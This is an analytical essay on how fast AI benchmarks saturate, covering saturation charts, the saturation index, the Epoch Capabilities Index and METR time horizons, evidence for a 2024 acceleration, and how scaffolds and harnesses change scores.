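The best-known chart of benchmarks saturating faster is from Kiela and colleagues (2021), who made it for the launch of Dynabench, a platform for tests that people keep updating as models improve. *Dynatask* (2022), a later paper about the same platform, reports that systems took several years to saturate MNIST (handwritten digits), Switchboard (telephone speech) and ImageNet, all released between 1992 and 2009, but only about a year to saturate SQuAD (questions about a passage of text), GLUE and SuperGLUE, all released between 2016 and 2019.

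The chart makes progress look fast partly because every line rises the same distance, from −1 for the first baseline to 0 for human performance. Suppose people score 90% on two tests and the best system gains 10 points a year on both. If systems start at 80% on one test and 40% on the other, the first line reaches human level in one year and the second in five. The first line looks five times as steep, although scores rise by the same number of points each year on both tests.

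The scale depends just as much on the choice of human baseline. On MMLU, with GPT-3 as the starting point, GPT-4 would be at −0.07 against the expert estimate, just short of human level, but at +5.5 against the crowd workers.

The comparison also mixes fields, since the three slow benchmarks test vision and speech while the three fast ones test language. Ott and colleagues found that large gains in language processing clustered around 2018 and 2019, when GLUE and SuperGLUE came out. The fast climbs may therefore reflect a single burst of progress in language processing, measured several times. In computer vision, they found many different patterns and no simple trend.

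In 2023 Contextual AI, a company Kiela works for, updated the chart with newer language benchmarks. Their lines were slightly less steep than those for GLUE and SuperGLUE, though they should have been steeper if models had been mastering each new benchmark faster than the last. The company says this is because researchers had responded to GLUE and SuperGLUE by writing much harder tests, and had begun to test models with few or no worked examples. The change in testing makes the comparison less fair, because earlier systems had usually trained on examples from the benchmark itself. Progress on the newer tests was still much faster than on those from before the deep-learning boom.

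### Curves fitted to frontier scores

Krakauer surveyed the years that the Dynabench chart mostly does not cover. He collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025, and fitted growth curves to the frontier scores on five of the benchmarks.

One shape of curve fits clearly better than the others on only two of the five benchmarks. A gap of Δ between two AIC values means the better fit has about exp(Δ/2) times as much support from the data. On MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, the best curve has less than twice the support of the runner-up. On MATH, the straight line has about 40 times the support of the logistic curve. On GPQA Diamond, the logistic curve has over 600 times the support of the straight line.

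The result for GPQA Diamond is based on eight record scores, and Krakauer's logistic curve has four adjustable parameters. The standard correction for small samples adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the AIC, where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. This shrinks the logistic curve's lead over the straight line from 13 points to 2. If the size of the random error also counts as a parameter, the straight line is ahead. Krakauer calls the sample small and his conclusions provisional. So these fits don't establish that frontier scores on any of the five benchmarks follow a logistic curve over time, and the straight-line fit on MATH is evidence against a general rule.

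Krakauer also fitted straight lines to the scores of all models, rather than only the record holders. The slopes ranged from 9 percentage points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH. At that rate, a climb from 25% to 75% on MATH would take 18 months, compared with 21 to 25 in the dated record. On MMLU, the thresholds are 34 raw points apart after correction for guessing and faulty questions. Covering that distance at 9 points a year would take 45 months, compared with 29 to 49 in the dated record. The slopes roughly match the recorded durations, but they can't show whether progress sped up, because each averages over the whole period.

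The five benchmarks also provide less evidence than five independent ones would. Among 19 models with scores on all five, a single factor accounts for 90% of the variation. After Krakauer removes the general improvement over time, the factor still accounts for 77%. A model that does unusually well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on the others. GPT-4, for example, took the frontier past 75% on both MMLU and GSM8K in March 2023, so treating these as two separate signs of rapid progress would partly count the same event twice.

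### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues ask whether researchers can still use a benchmark to rank the best models. They examined 60 text benchmarks, took the five highest scores on each from a public leaderboard, and calculated:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ is the highest score, s₅ is the fifth highest, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. R is therefore the gap between first and fifth place, measured in standard errors. The saturation index, exp(−R²), equals 1 if all five scores are the same and falls towards 0 as R grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

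Their worked example is MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 came fifth with 98.2%, a gap of 0.010. The standard error uses the square root of the number of questions, so 500 problems count as only 22.4:

SE = √((0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4) ≈ 0.034

R is then 0.010 / 0.034, or about 0.30, and the index is exp(−0.30²), or about 0.92. The table gives their results for this benchmark and four others.

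| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | R | Saturation index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | Very high |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | Very high |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | High |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | Moderate |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | Low |

The index depends heavily on its use of the square root. If all 500 problems counted in full, R for MATH-500 would be 1.4 and the index would drop from 0.92 to 0.14, which is low. The levels are also hard to reconcile with the study's own significance test, under which the top models are indistinguishable whenever R is below 1.96. By that test, even the top five models on Humanity's Last Exam are indistinguishable, despite an 11-point gap.

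A benchmark can have a high saturation index before models have nearly solved it. The best score on LiveBench was only about 79%, but the top five models were so close together that the index was 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, meaning that the top scores are close together but still short of the ceiling. They note that stagnation is hard to distinguish in practice from nearly solving the benchmark, and the index treats the highest observed score as the ceiling. Stagnation can end when developers find a better method, and Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example. A benchmark stuck at 40% could therefore have a high index long before scores reached 75%.

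By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

### Age without duration

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 42.9% of the benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index rose from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.60 in the oldest. This trend is not statistically significant because the sample is small. Even with 30 benchmarks in each of these two groups, the difference of 11.6 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 25 points. The real groups must be smaller, because the 60 benchmarks also include a middle group.

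Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless name age and test size as the two most consistent predictors of saturation. They base this on a regression that also includes citations, answer format, language and several other properties. With that many predictors and only 60 benchmarks, the finding about age is tentative and needs more data.

More importantly for the pace of progress, the study does not measure how long benchmarks took to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index from a single snapshot of each leaderboard. The snapshot shows a benchmark's age but not the date it became saturated. A saturated benchmark that is 18 months old took at most 18 months to saturate, but one that is 70 months old could have taken 10 months or 69.

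A single snapshot can't show whether saturation has sped up. That would require knowing how many of the older benchmarks were already saturated at the age of two. If the share was far below 42.9%, saturation has probably sped up, and if it was about the same, it hasn't. Some of the ages are also questionable. The study dates MATH-500 to March 2021, when the full MATH benchmark appeared, although the 500-problem set came later.

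Akhtar and colleagues also tested whether certain kinds of benchmark last longer. Many researchers recommend private test sets, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, but it compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones, so it could have missed a considerable protective effect. Benchmarks written by experts looked more durable than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of age from that of who wrote the questions.

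Benchmarks with more questions had lower saturation. Part of this follows from the formula, since a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a higher R. If MATH-500 had 8,000 problems and the same scores, its index would be 0.71 instead of 0.92. Larger tests make it easier to rank models with similar scores, but scores don't necessarily rise more slowly on them.

### Selection and the claim of ever-faster saturation

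Several sources state or imply that benchmarks are saturating faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for one-year gains of 48.9 percentage points on GPQA and 67.3 on SWE-bench. GPQA questions have four answer options, so correcting for guessing raises its gain to about 65 points. At these rates, going from 25% to 75% would take about nine months on either benchmark.

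*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) gathers evidence that saturation is becoming more common. Its best example, from the International AI Safety Report, is that AI systems improved from 33% to 70% on PhD-level science questions within 15 months. The paper also cites Ott and colleagues' finding that only half of language benchmarks have results from three or more dates, and treats it as a sign of decline over time. But that figure is a single count of the whole collection, so it can't show a trend, and Ott and colleagues attribute it mainly to benchmarks that never became popular.

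These examples of rapid progress are real but not a random sample. Research concentrates on a few benchmarks. In Papers With Code, the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%. Akhtar and colleagues started with 190 benchmarks from developers' reports, kept those that appeared in at least five reports, and then added some to fill gaps. A new benchmark can meet that condition only if developers adopt it quickly, and they have more reason to adopt one on which their models are improving. Slow or neglected benchmarks are therefore more likely to be missing, especially among the newest. The AI Index's largest one-year gains are selected even more strongly, because they are memorable for being large. Stanford HAI's data also include TaxEval, on which scores hardly moved.

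A benchmark's difficulty at launch also affects the comparison. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises designers to aim for benchmarks on which the best models initially score 0.1% to 10%. It also quotes SWE-bench's creator Ofir Press, who suggests making questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better. If designers follow this advice, newer benchmarks should take longer to saturate after release. It would be evidence of faster progress if they saturated as quickly as older ones.

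The 25-to-75 time leaves out the slow start, so a low launch score doesn't directly lengthen it, but the way designers get that score may shorten it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* explains that as models improve, the easiest questions are the first to stop distinguishing between them. A designer who wants a low launch score will leave such questions out. This may narrow the range of difficulty and so speed up the climb, as it may have done on ARC-AGI-2. None of these surveys measures how much narrower the range is on newer benchmarks, so they can't show how much of the speed comes from this.

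A forum post, *General capability*, describes benchmarks as "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that people design tests in response to what current models can do. The post suggests that the apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024 could be an artefact of measurement. A flaw shared by the tests could explain why the acceleration appears in both the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons. Nobody has yet confirmed this explanation, and it would also need to account for why the flaw grew worse in 2024.

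Unfinished benchmarks are the third source of bias. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* reports that by November 2025, a model had scored at least 80% on nearly every benchmark in the paper's collection released before 2025. This is stronger evidence of speed than the saturation index because it limits how long models can have taken to reach that score. If a model had reached 80% on a 2024 benchmark by then, it did so within 23 months of the benchmark's release. But the paper doesn't report how many benchmarks from 2019 or 2020 had 80% scores equally soon after release, so this pace can't be compared with that of earlier years. The finding also can't show how fast models will master the 2025 benchmarks, since most of the unsolved benchmarks were less than a year old.

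ImageNet lasted several years and GLUE lasted one, a difference large enough that most of these objections don't overturn it, at least for language tests. For changes since 2020, the few dated records of individual benchmarks are still better evidence than any of the surveys. Akhtar and colleagues call for leaderboard data that track each benchmark continuously, which would let researchers compare older and newer benchmarks at the same age.

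## Statistical models that put benchmarks on one scale

If its assumptions hold, a statistical model can show how much of a fast climb comes from better AI models and how much from a narrow range of difficulty, which the dated records can't show. It does this by estimating each AI model's capability and each benchmark's spread of difficulty together. The best current estimates suggest that frontier capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and that newer benchmarks span a somewhat narrower range of difficulty. Both estimates depend on what counts as a unit of capability, which is the weakest part of the method.

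### One number per model and two per benchmark

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one formula to all of them:

score = logistic(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Ho and colleagues compare capability to a chess player's rating and difficulty to the rating of a chess puzzle.

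Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer program finds the values that make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. This works because the tests overlap. If GPT-4 took tests A and B while GPT-5 took tests B and C, their scores on B link all three tests. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer scores because those models provide too few links. They left release dates and training costs out of the program's input, so nothing in the method favored steady progress over time.

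Educational testers have long used similar formulas, known as item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams. The formulas are usually applied to single questions, but Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question because only total scores are available for many benchmarks. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice.

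The size of the unit is arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same formula but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current version.

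One number per AI model predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average. But some companies' models are better at certain kinds of task than their general capability suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below its prediction. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models tended to beat their predictions and several Claude models scored below theirs. The frontier score on a coding benchmark can therefore rise faster than general capability.

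### From slope to months

The formula also gives the capability that goes with any score p:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

At a score of 25%, the logarithm is −ln 3, and at 75% it is +ln 3. Subtracting one capability from the other removes D and leaves the width of the climb:

width = 2 ln 3 / α ≈ 2.2 / α

If capability grows at a steady rate, then:

25-to-75 time = width / capability growth per year

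A benchmark's difficulty affects when the climb starts but not how long it lasts. Only the slope and the growth rate affect its length.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8.3 ECI points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. On a benchmark with a width of 15 points (a slope of about 0.15), the climb would take about 22 months at the earlier rate and 12 months at the later one. On a benchmark half as wide, it would take only about 11 months at the earlier rate. A climb of about a year could therefore reflect either faster progress or a narrower benchmark.

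Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* explains that the width depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off this creates for someone writing 1,000 questions. Questions of similar difficulty measure small differences precisely, but only within a narrow range of capability. Questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range, but the results are noisier because there are few questions at each level.

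Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. ARC-AGI-1 has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, which tests whether a model can write working code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. Between ECI 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI-1, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

The table applies the formula to these two benchmarks and three others. The slope for FrontierMath Tier 4 comes from *A benchmark is a sensor*, which matches a score of 50% with an ECI of 161.6 and a score of 95% with an ECI of 176. The slopes for GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, are rougher because they come from a simple logistic fit to the scores in *Interpreting ECI*.

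| Benchmark | Released | Slope | Width (ECI points) | Months at 8.3 points a year | Months at 15.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0.21 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | 0.12 | 18 | 26 | 14 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | December 2024 | 0.25 | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| WeirdML | January 2025 | 0.08 | 27 | 40 | 21 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 0.20 | 11 | 16 | 8 |

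The predicted times are reasonably close to the dated records. FrontierMath Tier 4 took at most 11 months, compared with a prediction of 8 at the later rate. ARC-AGI-1 took 10 to 14 months, longer than the predicted 8.

The formula can also be used to calculate a benchmark's width from its recorded time. ARC-AGI-2 took three to four months to go from 25% to 75%. At 15.5 points a year, its width would have to be between 3 and 6 points, or a third to a half of the width of ARC-AGI-1. Either ARC-AGI-2's tasks are unusually similar in difficulty, or models improved faster on these puzzles than in general. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have been climbing for at least 13 months, so at the same growth rate its width would be at least 17 points.

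### Whether newer benchmarks are narrower

The five slopes in the table show no clear trend with benchmark age. ARC-AGI-1 is the oldest of the five but one of the narrower, while WeirdML is one of the newest and easily the widest. Comparing only the two mathematics benchmarks that models have largely solved would suggest that widths had halved, from 18 points on GSM8K to 9 on OTIS Mock AIME.

Critics of the ECI informally compared slopes across the whole index and found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as high, on average, as those of older benchmarks. The fitting program normally includes a penalty that pulls the slopes closer together. Without it, the newer slopes are about twice as high.

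A slope 1.5 times as steep shortens the time from 25% to 75% by a third, even if progress doesn't speed up. But among benchmarks with complete records, those from the later period covered that range two to five times as fast as the early ones. Narrower tests would therefore explain only part of the change, unless the benchmarks with complete records narrowed by more than the average.

The slopes of the newest benchmarks are also uncertain. Ho and colleagues note that most models still score low on these benchmarks, where the logistic curve is nearly flat, and think this makes the benchmarks look harder than they are. It also makes the slope hard to estimate, because few scores come from the steep part of the curve. Selection may matter too, since the index favours unsaturated benchmarks that many researchers use.

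### Evidence that growth sped up in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 models that had set a new record and compared how well their progress was described by a single straight line and by two straight lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 dates for the break and chose the one that gave the smallest errors.

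| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Growth after divided by growth before | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

If the benchmarks themselves had stayed the same, the time to go from 25% to 75% would have fallen by almost half, according to the best estimate. The interval runs from about a quarter to two thirds.

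The evidence for a break is moderate. The two-line description has a lower AIC, 43.6 against 48.8, which gives it about 13 times as much support from the data. But 17 points are few for a description with four adjustable parameters, and the standard small-sample correction reduces the advantage to about four times. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, and the two-line description had the lower AIC in 90% of them.

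The early scores are also much less certain than the later ones. GPT-4's ECI is 125.8, with an interval from 115 to 133, a range equal to about two years of progress at the earlier rate. Epoch AI did not compare its two lines with a smooth exponential curve here, so the analysis doesn't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

Ho and colleagues found a similar break on their own scale, also in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it, or 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. In simulated data where progress never sped up, their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study, rather than as proof. Their finding is not independent of Epoch AI's, since both use the same approach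 and much of the same data.

If growth became 1.85 times as fast and slopes became 1.5 times as steep, climbs would become about 2.8 times as fast, which is within the two-to-fivefold range from the dated records. This is only a consistency check, because the ECI draws on many of the same scores.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the growth in capability comes from better algorithms rather than more training computation. They compared models of different sizes within families that share a training recipe, such as Meta's LLaMA. They estimate that if training computation stayed constant, capability would still grow by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 units overall. At that rate, benchmarks would take nearly twice as long to go from 25% to 75%. But the estimate is based on only three model families, and the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

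### Eight curves on four metrics

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader test that compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML.

The simplest curve was a single straight line. A second used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. A third allowed one break at any date. The other five could bend upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

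Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, because a flexible curve can always fit past data closely. It fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, measured the errors in its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. It also removed single observations, or blocks of 10% of the data, to see whether a different curve would perform best. The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data, including one that used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

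Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. At that pace, a climb that would have taken 22 months takes 7 to 11.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in pace.

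Several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines on individual measures, so the test can't establish an exact growth rate. It also can't show which change in the models mattered most, because within the same few months developers began to use more computation when models answer questions, more reinforcement learning in training, and written-out reasoning.

The timing of the test also favours curves that suit reasoning models. For the ECI, the predictions start in June 2024, so the test mostly measures how well each curve predicts the period after the suspected break. Epoch AI also chose its candidate curves after it knew that reasoning models had done well.

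The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The result is therefore stronger evidence for shorter 25-to-75 times on coding and mathematics benchmarks than on tests of skills such as writing or legal judgement.

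### METR's time horizon

METR estimates a model's time horizon by recording how long skilled people take on a set of software tasks and testing which ones the model completes. It then fits a logistic curve to show how the model's success rate falls as task length, measured by the time people take, increases on a logarithmic scale. The horizon is the task length at which this curve passes 50%.

METR's formula is nearly the same as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, while the ECI infers it from AI scores.

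In the METR data that Epoch AI published with its ECI analysis, time horizons rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. These figures imply a doubling about every eight months over the first period and about every four months over the second. These rates depend on the choice of models, but METR's own analysis found a similar change, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to about four during 2024. Epoch AI fitted a break to the METR data and found a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

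METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models precisely. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes (about 2 to 20 hours). The model averaged 75% on the tasks, so it failed too few of them for the curve to show clearly where its success rate drops to 50%. The horizons of stronger models released since then are even harder to measure with the same tasks.

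The average scores also give a 25-to-75 time for METR's own tasks. GPT-4 was the first model in the data to score above 25%, with 36%. The score was still 72% when OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 75% five days later. The climb therefore took at least 32 months, even though ARC-AGI-2 climbed past 25% during the same period. It was probably slow because the tasks vary widely in length. A model with a horizon of about one minute would score roughly 25%, so the climb to 75% took about eight doublings of the horizon.

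### From doubling times to a 25-to-75 time

The same reasoning predicts the 25-to-75 time for any benchmark whose task lengths are known. Suppose the lengths are lognormal, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve, with a standard deviation of two doublings. If the median task takes an hour, about two thirds of the tasks take between 15 minutes and four hours. Suppose also that a model completes every task shorter than its time horizon and fails every longer one.

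The model's score is then the share of tasks shorter than its horizon. On a bell curve, the 25% and 75% points lie 0.674 standard deviations below and above the middle. The horizon must therefore grow by:

2 × 0.674 × 2 ≈ 2.7 doublings

This takes about 19 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 11 months if it doubles every four. The median length doesn't affect the result, just as the difficulty D dropped out of the earlier derivation. With a standard deviation of one doubling, the times would halve, to about 9 and 5 months.

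Real models fail some short tasks and complete some long ones. Suppose the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, following a bell curve that also has a standard deviation of two doublings. The two spreads combine to √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 doublings. The climb from 25% to 75% then takes 3.8 doublings, which is 27 months at the slower rate and 15 at the faster one. The simple version therefore tends to give times that are too short.

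The calculation also assumes that horizons on the benchmark grow at the same rate as on METR's software tasks. METR's comparison across domains, along with other less careful measurements, suggests that time horizons grow exponentially in many fields, but a prediction for another kind of task should use that kind's own doubling time. Human working time is also only a partial guide to difficulty, since tedious tasks can take people a long time without being hard.

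The ECI and METR's time horizons show nearly the same acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, ECI growth of 8.3 points a year means the horizon doubles every 7.2 months, and growth of 15.5 points a year means it doubles every 3.9 months. METR's figures are seven and four months.

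Ho and colleagues tested the relationship between the two scales more directly. Their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on a single benchmark explained a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. But the two scales are not fully independent, because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the inputs to the ECI.

### Whether the scales have real units

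All these calculations treat an ECI point as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that a gain from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as a gain from 140 to 150. It also says that a growth rate in points per year means nothing by itself, but that a change in the rate shows that progress has sped up or slowed down.

Critics object that even the change in rate may be an artefact. Scores show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A student who gets six answers right isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. Stretching the upper half of the ECI scale would leave every model's rank the same but make steady progress look like an acceleration.

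The distances between models on the ECI depend on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which predicted scores about equally well but implies different distances. Rising from 75% to 97% takes more than twice as large a gain in capability as rising from 50% to 75% if the curve is logistic, but a slightly smaller gain than rising from 50% to 75% if it is a straight line.

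This uncertainty matters less when many benchmarks overlap, because a model near the ceiling of one test is usually in the middle range of another, where scores are more informative. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points. The critics accept that using a different curve would not change the broad picture of the ECI much.

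Designing benchmarks around current models is a more serious problem. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are also the main strengths of reasoning models. Adding these benchmarks may have shifted the index from general capability towards those strengths. Part of the acceleration in 2024 would then reflect a change in what people chose to test. The steeper slopes of newer benchmarks and the steady trend on WeirdML fit this explanation, but neither proves it.

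METR's time horizon may have a similar flaw. Its task set combines very short software actions with much longer tasks, and the trend in scores turns upwards at around 25%, close to where the longer tasks begin. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply than the short ones, steady progress would appear to speed up at that point.

Parts of this objection have good answers. The statistical model estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so narrower tests with steeper slopes don't by themselves make the ECI accelerate. For the acceleration to be an artefact, either the shape of the curve must differ between older and newer benchmarks, or the newer ones must measure a different mix of abilities.

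Time horizons are also measured in minutes, a unit that exists outside AI testing. A doubling from one minute to two is a definite change in the length of tasks that a model can complete, though people can disagree about what it means for capability. Few would want to measure capability directly in minutes, because the 175-minute rise from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 4.5 would then count for more than all the progress up to Opus 4.1, which came to 114 minutes. Counting doublings avoids this odd result, but it doesn't establish that every doubling is an equal gain in capability.

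Ho and colleagues also tested whether developers' focus on certain benchmarks inflates the scale. They compared capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading developers report with those estimated from benchmarks that they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that tuning for particular tests doesn't inflate the scale much, but it doesn't rule out a general shift in testing towards mathematics and coding.

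Impressions from using the models are not a reliable check either. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0 unit, compared with 0.6 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later progress less noticeable, but they say their estimates for early models are less reliable. Without an agreed unit, neither the scale nor the impressions can show which step was larger.

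The 25-to-75 time doesn't have this problem because it is just the number of months between two scores. The problem arises when someone uses a shorter time as evidence that capability is growing faster.

Repeating the search for a break using only benchmarks from before 2024 could test the objection, because the mix of tests would stay fixed. But frontier models have saturated most of those benchmarks, and scores near the ceiling are a poor measure of how fast capability is growing. Ho and colleagues refit their model 100 times after dropping benchmarks at random, and the median growth rate barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.54 units a year. That doesn't settle the question, because a random selection keeps roughly the same mix of old and new benchmarks, and they checked the average growth rate rather than the break.

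## The same model in different scaffolds

The capability estimates in the previous section treat a score as a property of the model, but the scaffold also affects it. When testers kept the model fixed and changed only the scaffold, the changes in score ranged from less than one point to 80 points. A scaffold that helps equally throughout a climb brings forward the dates when scores reach 25% and 75%, but leaves the time between them unchanged. It shortens that time only if it helps more at 75% than at 25%.

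### What a scaffold adds

A language model by itself can only read its input and write an answer. With tools, it can also write a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's next input. The model can then, for example, write a short program instead of doing a long calculation in words.

The design of the tools also affects scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models on a set of software tasks in two scaffolds. Terminus 2 offers only a command line, while Codex CLI is OpenAI's own coding agent. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 37.4% in Terminus 2 and 52.1% in Codex CLI. With Codex CLI, it beat the full-size GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2, which scored 50.5%.

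Scaffolds also manage context, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. On a long task, the scaffold may drop the oldest messages, replace them with a summary or store notes in files. If it drops something useful, the model has to work it out again.

A scaffold can also make several attempts and select one. As in the earlier pass@5 example, five tries can turn a 30% success rate into an 83% chance of at least one correct answer, but the scaffold must choose among them without access to the answer key. If it chose correctly 70% of the time when there was a correct answer to choose, it would score 58%, almost twice the score of a single try.

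Some scaffolds check answers before submitting them, for example by running code against tests or comparing a figure with a second source. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) analysed agent logs from three benchmarks and found that agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Checking may not have caused all of this difference, since some tasks may be easier both to solve and to check.

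Finally, a scaffold can divide the work among model calls with different instructions. One call may write a plan, several may try different approaches, and another may review the results. Most advanced scaffolds combine several of these methods, so comparing two scaffolds rarely shows which method caused the difference in scores.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

Context management matters a great deal on ARC-AGI-3 because a system has to learn each game's rules over many moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives September 2026 results for one model in two harnesses on the same private games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses context features built by the model's developer. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and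 compact long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Difference (points) | Standard cost (thousands) | Adapter cost (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26 | $17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37 | $18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41 | $19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48 | $19 |
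| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38 | $21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50 | $23 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 34 points higher in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize says the Standard harness already gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game. The gain therefore comes from the model retaining more of its earlier work.

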